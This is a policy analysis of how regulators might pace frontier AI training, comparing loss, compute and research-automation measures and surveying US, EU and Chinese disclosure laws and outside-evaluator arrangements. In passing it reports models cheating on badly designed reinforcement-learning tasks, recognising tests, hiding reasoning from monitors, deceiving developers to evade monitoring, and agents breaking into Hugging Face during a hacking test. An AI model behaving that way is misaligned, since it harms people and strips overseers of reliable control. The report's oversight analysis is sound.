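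Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, or that further training could make it so, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. This seems right to me for 2024 and 2025, when, as Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, but would have had a clear warning in 2026, when loss began to fall again and the mathematical results followed.

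One worry about riskier training is that companies that can't pretrain a stronger model will instead apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller one, where a badly designed task can teach the model to cheat to raise its score. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour give some support to the idea that larger pretrained models behave better. The scores, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order of increasing size. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan himself cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could lower the scores without any improvement in behaviour.

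Kaplan would combine a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than set a single limit on loss. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Developers would also wait for a set time before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

The capability index covers reinforcement learning, the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal. But a developer can only score a model that already exists, so the index gives a regulator little warning before a training run. Pachocki also points out that tests become outdated, and that the ones researchers used for GPT-3 were of little use by the time of GPT-4. A company under a limit on test scores would also have a motive to score badly, just as it would under a limit on loss.

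The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan supports sharing loss data. Kaplan also partly accepts Pachocki's concern that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. He still expects monitors to catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if companies strengthen the monitors as models grow.

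### How to compare two companies' losses

Loss per token is unsuitable for a common limit because companies cut text into tokens differently, so the number doesn't mean the same thing at every company. A model with shorter tokens makes more predictions for the same page, and each prediction tends to be easier, since the end of a word is easy to guess from its beginning.

Take an invented example. A test text comes to 250,000 tokens for Model A, which has a loss of 0.90 per token, and to 325,000 tokens for Model B, which has a loss of 0.72. Their total losses on the text are:

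Model A: 250,000 × 0.90 = 225,000

Model B: 325,000 × 0.72 = 234,000

Model B has the lower loss per token but predicts the text worse. A common limit of 0.75 per token would stop Model B's developer and let the developer of the better model continue.

Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would overstate how close Anthropic is to it. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. The problem can also arise within one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change in how the company split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

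The adjustment is indeed easy. Everyone measures the same text and divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes (the units in which computers store it), which doesn't depend on anybody's tokens:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of bytes

If the text in the example is a million bytes long, Model A scores 0.225 and Model B 0.234, which puts them in the right order. A developer that trains mostly on code will do well on code, so a fair shared test would need several kinds of text. The text should also be recent enough that no model has been trained on it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could put together such a dataset pretty easily.

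Companies could still cheat if they had to report loss per byte. They usually want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, and it's not hard to make a good model look bad. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

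An auditor would notice that, so a cheat would presumably try something milder. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give almost no probability (about one in 500 million, or a loss of 20) to some harmless tokens that make up 1% of the text. If nothing else changes, the average becomes

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.89

and the model looks only a little better than GPT-4. Keeping the test text secret prevents a company from spoiling its model's predictions on just those pages, but it wouldn't prevent this trick, which works on almost any text.

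An auditor with access to the training code and data could prevent this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read both and give the model some extra training to reveal anything the company has hidden. In the example, brief ordinary training should teach the model to predict the missing tokens again, and the loss would drop back towards 0.70. Cases without obvious cheating are harder. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, and it's unclear how to compare that model's loss with an ordinary model's.

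In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

### Would a limit on loss be worth having?

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but less good than other ways to slow AI development.

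Their main concern, besides gaming, is that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that nobody could use yet. A company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could apply months of discoveries at once and quickly catch up to where it would have been. A thief could also steal the methods and use them immediately. The authors would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Even if that research continued, they think the delay would be harmful only if the later burst of progress did more harm than the extra time did good.

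Larsen and colleagues also take reinforcement learning seriously. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues treat this as a reason to add other limits, while Kaplan treats a similar point as a reason not to rely on loss. The choice depends on whether a partial rule would lead to a better one or take its place. Larsen and colleagues expect that a first working standard would make later ones easier to agree on. Kaplan has the more immediate worry that a company could respond to the partial rule by doing more reinforcement learning the next day. If that is a serious risk, a limit on loss should probably not come into force without some test of the finished models.

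### AI's share of AI research

Compute and loss describe one model at a time, so they give a regulator little warning that the gap between models is about to shrink because AI systems have begun to do the research. Pachocki thinks this could happen to pretraining as soon as 2027, with a rush of discoveries like the one his company saw in mathematics. He attributes the steep fall in loss for OpenAI's models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

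In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the framework would give federal officials a closer look at AI's role in that work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

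The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants much of the same information but would let companies choose whether to publish the most sensitive part, the figures on research automation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask companies to share what drives AI progress in general, which research tasks AI can do, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and what values and principles it trains its models to follow. They want Congress to require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the models' intended behaviour, and to protect whistleblowers.

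Fist and colleagues think commercial secrecy is a manageable problem, except for some details of new breakthroughs, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical figures. They also point out that openness used to be normal. For example, OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020. The exchange of loss curves is a decent argument for the voluntary approach, since Anthropic followed OpenAI within two weeks without any law. But each company chose its own test and can stop publishing if it dislikes its next result.

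In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this figure, so an outsider would want to know how often human raters agree with them.

Even a perfectly accurate figure for AI's share of research would be hard to interpret. If AI took over 26% of a company's research and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% of the time it used to, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If people instead carried on exactly as before and AI added three minor experiments for every one of theirs, AI's share would be 75%, but the original research would be no faster. A reader commented on the blog of Redwood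 Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI changes which work a company does, so the fraction that AI performs is not very informative.

A regulator would learn more from an estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving. METR's review of Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The range is wide, and other researchers can't fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind them. The estimate also depends on which models the reviewer can see. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's own figure rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 after recent internal models were added.

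Companies could also report how they divide their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular disclosures, checked by an independent auditor, of how much goes to customers, to safety research and to making models more capable. In its example disclosure, 64% goes to capabilities work and 19% to serving customers. These figures show how much research a company can run, though not whether a person or an AI did it. An auditor can also count chip-hours more objectively than they can judge who led the research.

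It is hard to decide what counts as capabilities work, and a company could relabel an experiment as safety research or product development. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors a definition that includes some harmless work over one that misses harmful work, and it excludes activities that use very little compute. That exclusion is sensible for a limit on chips, but it could miss a small experiment with an important result.

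### Before, during and after a run

The best quantity to ask for depends on when the regulator asks.

| Quantity | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A good estimate from the chips and days booked | A running total to compare with billing records | A final total, but only a rough guide to capability |
| Loss per byte on a shared text | The developer's forecast from smaller runs | Progress towards an agreed limit | A comparison between companies' pretrained models |
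| AI's share of research | A hint of how soon better methods may arrive | Very little about this particular run | Evidence of whether the new model is taking over more research |

Compute is the most useful figure to report before a run because the company can hardly claim not to know it. A forecast of the loss is also worth requesting, since it reflects any better methods the company plans to use. Developers can forecast loss fairly well, but they can't forecast what a model with that loss will be able to do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

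During pretraining, the developer can measure the loss of each saved copy of the model and stop if it reaches an agreed limit. This no longer works once reinforcement learning begins, because the model can improve a great deal while the loss of the pretrained model underneath stays the same. From then on, the regulator needs repeated capability tests.

After the run, the regulator should give more weight to a capability score for the finished model than to compute or loss. The model's effect on the speed of research takes longer to measure, because staff must first use it for a while. If their work has sped up, the company's next run may be ready sooner than the dates on file suggest, and the regulator should ask for a new schedule.

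## What must developers disclose by law, to whom and when?

In most places, developers can keep their compute, loss and dates private until they release a model. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before a training run. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but regulators there mostly learn of a model when the company starts using it or releases it. The United States almost had a permanent federal requirement to report planned training runs, but President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

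| Regime | Who must report | What they report, and when | Recipient | What stays confidential | Maximum penalty | When the regulator learns of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and draft rule of 2024 (order revoked in 2025) | Anyone in the US planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP or acquiring a very large cluster | Plans for the next six months, every quarter | Commerce Department | Everything, unless the president decides otherwise | $10,000 or a year in prison | Usually before it starts |
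| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the EU market | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | European Commission | Trade secrets in filings | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Before it starts or early in the run |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Public report by release; internal-use risk summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation | During internal use or at release |
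| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a statement of owners and contacts | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | During internal use or at release |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | As in California | As in New York for incidents; also a yearly outside audit | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | During internal use or at release |
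| US order of June 2026 | Developers that agree to take part | Early access to the model before wider release | Federal government | No statutory rule | None | Shortly before release |
| China's generative AI rules of 2023 | Providers of public services that could influence opinion, at any amount of compute | Security assessment and filing before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Trade secrets that officials learn in the review | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Before release |

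### The federal rule on planned runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very capable general models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

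The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed permanent quarterly reporting in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, anyone in the United States planning a run of more than 10²⁶ operations within six months would email the bureau. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with no more large runs or clusters to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

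Reports were due every three months and each covered the following six months, so a run planned well in advance would first appear three to six months before it started. Anthropic's plan to begin pretraining in November 2026 would have belonged in the report due on 15 July if the company had already made the plan and expected the run to pass the threshold. The report due on 15 October might then have shown the delay.

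A company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May could have waited until 15 July to report it, 75 days into the run. This would probably have been rare, since developers need months to find enough chips, but a duty to report any new plan within two weeks would have prevented such a delay.

Officials could have compared the cluster reports with the training reports. The draft set the threshold for reporting a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips at the rounded H100 speed of 10¹⁵. But at 40% utilisation, 30,000 such chips would do 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days, so a company could do a reportable run on a cluster it didn't have to report.

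The draft counted reinforcement learning as training but left unclear whether a developer had to add it to the pretraining total. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 8 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning might have argued that these were two runs, both under the limit. The later state laws add up the operations from all stages.

The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. The bureau therefore had to justify the rule mostly in terms of military supply. It argued that the armed forces would need to know which models existed and whether they were reliable, and that the country should prepare for adversaries who used such models. The act was a somewhat awkward basis for a safety rule, but it offered strong confidentiality and didn't require a new vote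 in Congress.

It also meant that one president could undo what another had done. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Two months later Trump revoked Biden's order, and the quarterly reports never began.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of the provider learning that it will. For a frontier run, the company should know this well before training starts.

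The Commission took this view in its guidelines of July 2025. It expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. They can multiply chips, speed, utilisation and time, or they can start from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters (weights) on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The guidelines accept a 30% margin of error, which is too small to change that model's status. Even a developer that waited until it had crossed the threshold would have to notify the Commission quite early in a large run, since the 100,000-chip example passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days.

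The legal duty to give notice before training is less certain. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, and a court could read it differently. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model in Texas only for its own staff might therefore argue that it had no duty to notify the Commission, at least until it planned to offer the model in Europe.

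Article 52 requires the notice to include evidence that the model meets or will meet the threshold, but not a start date, an end date or a date of first internal use. Providers must keep fuller technical documentation, including the training compute and the length of training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. So the Commission can demand the figures for GPT-6 Astra that are missing from OpenAI's public documents, although a request may come long after the run.

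The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release it. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and theft of a model's weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

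The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. It could fine a company with $40 billion in yearly turnover up to $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will impose fines close to that limit.

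### What California learns, and when

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out a policy for regulating frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill. The result was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom approved in September 2025.

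SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past the compute threshold, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has started.

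The first document about a particular model may therefore be the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it makes the model available to outsiders. This report gives the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to include the compute used for training or the training dates. Developers don't have to publish a report when they send the model to a government institute for testing, because the law excludes access that is mainly for evaluation.

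Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The state could learn of a model earlier from these summaries.

That is a decent idea, but its timetable is rather loose. The hypothetical developer from earlier lets staff use a model 30 days after pretraining ends and releases it to customers 30 days after that. If the company sent its last summary the day before staff started, the next one could arrive about 60 days after the public release. The duty also covers only assessments that the company has made. A large developer must describe how it assesses internal use in its published safety framework, and then follow that framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to report when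 internal use begins.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

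Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause for missing documents and incident reports covers only large developers. If a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it would still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't face the $1 million penalty for failing to do so.

SB 53's threshold may be the bigger gap. If Anthropic's December disclosure is right, most of its 2026 Claude models need no transparency report under the law, unless reinforcement learning puts them above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold would probably cover more of them.

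By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this. Verification matters because SB 53 doesn't currently require an outsider to check a developer's compute figure, so a developer that understates it can avoid most of the duties.

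### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out tougher than California's law and ended up close to it. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final version cut the highest penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The final version also dropped the requirement that companies publish their safety plans before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the last amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

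The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill with the final wording, uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same transparency report. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They need the new state office's agreement to provide internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they can set another reasonable schedule themselves.

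New York also has the only state filing known to be due before development. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so it does not give notice of training runs. It lasts two years unless something in it changes, and a company could start and finish several runs in that time. Developers that work entirely outside New York can wait to file until they offer a model there.

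The same section requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The office might cite this phrase to ask for planned runs as well, but a developer would probably object that the legislature meant ownership and contacts. Even if the office won, the specific penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is little for a frontier developer. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets the larger penalties, of up to $1 million and $3 million, for failures such as a missing report or a false statement about catastrophic risk.

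Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which the other two states do not. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's briefing, calls the audit requirement the act's most significant departure from the other two laws. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

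The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

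An auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and publishes what the law requires. Since the law doesn't require a company to publish its training compute or dates, the audit won't necessarily cover them. A careful auditor would still want to know the compute of every recent model, because a model that the company wrongly placed below 10²⁶ FLOP should have had a transparency report. If auditors read their task broadly, the audit could become the first legal check in the United States on a developer's own compute figures.

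Illinois will require developers to have a safety framework from 2028, when the audits also begin. Incident reporting starts earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that penalties follow New York's structure and that private citizens can't sue.

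Two other California bills from 2025, as introduced, covered who checks AI systems but did not require developers to give notice of training. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors.

### Washington and Beijing

The federal government now asks for much less than Biden's order did. According to Stan, Trump's June 2026 order stopped well short of a mandatory regime. Developers can legally decline to give the government early access to a model, and those that grant it do so after most of the training is over.

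A stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is pending in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for not complying. The department could request details of the training, but the bill as introduced does not separately require developers to announce a planned run. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

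The newer proposals have not yet been drafted as laws. Amodei calls his an early outline and lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace. A regulator would presumably learn of a coming training run from the risk assessment he proposes before training. The October proposal that DiMolfetta reported concerns how companies use AI to build new models, which could reveal a faster pace of research without giving the date of any run.

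China requires something close to approval before an AI service is released, but pays little attention to training itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. These requirements have no compute threshold, so they can cover a small chatbot but not a huge model that only the company's engineers use. The rules suit a government concerned mainly with what the public will read, but they give the regulator no warning of a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

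### Who should receive the reports?

Who receives a report affects what a government can do with it. California and Illinois chose emergency offices, which can quickly alert police, hospitals and other agencies after an accident. These offices seem less suited to reviewing a technical summary of the risks from an unreleased model, because an official who normally plans for wildfires or floods would need expert help to notice that a company's assessment had left out an important test.

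New York put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already receives confidential filings from companies and has for years required banks to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The AI law makes large developers share the office's running costs, so the office can hire specialists without competing with other state programmes for money. The EU went further by setting up the AI Office, a technical regulator specifically for AI.

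Security agencies are generally better at keeping secrets, but a developer might reasonably fear that reporting a planned run to them would lead to a request for the model. The Commerce Department justified its rule partly by arguing that the government must be ready to make sure American models are available to the defence industry. For schedules of training runs, a civilian agency with technical staff and strict limits on access looks like the better choice, with arrangements to pass on urgent warnings.

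Researchers, journalists and rivals can compare a published report with other evidence. If a company falsely claims in its transparency report that outside evaluators took part, the evaluators can object. But a public document has to leave out anything that would help a thief, and companies will tend to interpret that broadly.

### How the laws protect trade secrets

The three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the original for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an attorney general later suspects that a redaction hid a violation.

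Reports that go straight to the state get stronger protection. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so a rival can't obtain them through a public records request. California must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office has more freedom to share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, which is useful in a crisis but means more people may see them.

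Illinois is more protective of companies' sensitive material in audits. A company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. The company sends the state a redacted version of the final report, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The auditor may therefore know more about the developer than the government does, and officials have to trust that the auditor read the redacted parts properly.

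The federal draft would have given the government much fuller information. Under the Defense Production Act, the department couldn't disclose what it had collected unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to the national defence. In the EU, the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect trade secrets and protect the information they obtain. These rules restrain officials who follow the law, but they do little to protect the information from a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the agency's computers.

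### Burden and leaks

The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time. This comes to about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies, or a little over eight weeks of work for one full-time employee, and 1,000 hours each if there were five, or around half a year. These figures rest on the agency's forecast for a rule that never took effect, so the actual hours could have been several times higher, though still a tiny burden for a company that could afford such a large training run.

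The better objection is that developers face overlapping duties in several states. From 2027, a large developer with models above the threshold will have to send internal-use summaries to more than one state, and may have to report the same incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A company can probably write one summary and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. All three states also let a developer meet its incident duties by following an equivalent federal rule, and Illinois extends this to risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These provisions will save work only once the federal government has adopted suitable rules.

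The argument that few firms have to report may also weaken over time, because more companies will pass a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as training runs grow. The Commerce Department expected to update its thresholds for this reason. Raising them would spare small companies from reporting, but it would also increase the number of efficient models that are exempt.

Leaks are a more serious worry than paperwork. In its Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, yet the draft had companies send their first notice by ordinary email. If companies had been required to report only planned training runs, the department could have left out the draft's questions about how they protect their model weights.

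Having so few firms also makes it harder to keep them anonymous. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about safety incidents. If only five or six developers could have had an incident, and one of them postponed a launch in the same month, readers will probably guess which company it was.

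## What can outside evaluators and employees confirm?

Apart from Illinois's future audits, the state laws rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. Anthropic's risk reports and model cards (the safety documents that accompany its models) already run to hundreds of pages. But in the September 2026 essay in which he first called for slower AI development, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long document may be incomplete.

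Amodei wants to embed outside evaluators in a company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

### What an evaluator could compare

Suppose a company has told a regulator that it won't start pretraining its next model before 15 January. An evaluator could read the internal plan, including older versions, and check who has reserved the chips. If the pretraining team has booked 80,000 chips from 20 December, either the filed date is wrong or the team needs the chips for something else, and the evaluator can ask which. These checks show whether the regulator got the same date as the company's own staff, but they don't prove what the company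 will do in January.

An evaluator could check a stated pause in training against the cluster's job records. The software that assigns chips to jobs normally logs when each job started and stopped, how many chips it used and who submitted it. The evaluator could pick out the large jobs that ran during the pause and inspect their code and outputs to see whether any of them continued the paused training.

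To check a risk report, an evaluator would ask for every test the company ran, including those left out of the report, and then judge whether the results support the conclusion. METR did some of this work in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned the method of a risk report in October but agreed that the risk was low. Someone who read only the published report would have had trouble telling whether its conclusion was wrong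 or just poorly supported.

An evaluator can also check which rules staff follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another "for real". Someone working on site could find out which one engineers consult before they start a training run.

All of this depends on complete records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. They noticed the gaps because they knew roughly what a full set should contain. An evaluator checking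 a training schedule would need similar knowledge, such as a list of all the company's clusters, to notice if the records left one out.

The gaps may have been innocent, and a company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could mislead them far more. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

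### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had put Amodei's idea into practice with METR. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

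METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This lets readers know that something is missing and whether METR thinks it should be. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei had also ruled out removing findings just because they were unfavourable.

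Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's design, such as its size and how its parts connect) are off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as things Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. Both may be true, but an evaluator who has seen the architecture and can't publish it can still use it to judge a claim about training, whereas one who has never seen it has to take part of the claim on trust.

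METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

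SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

### Can METR see and publish training plans?

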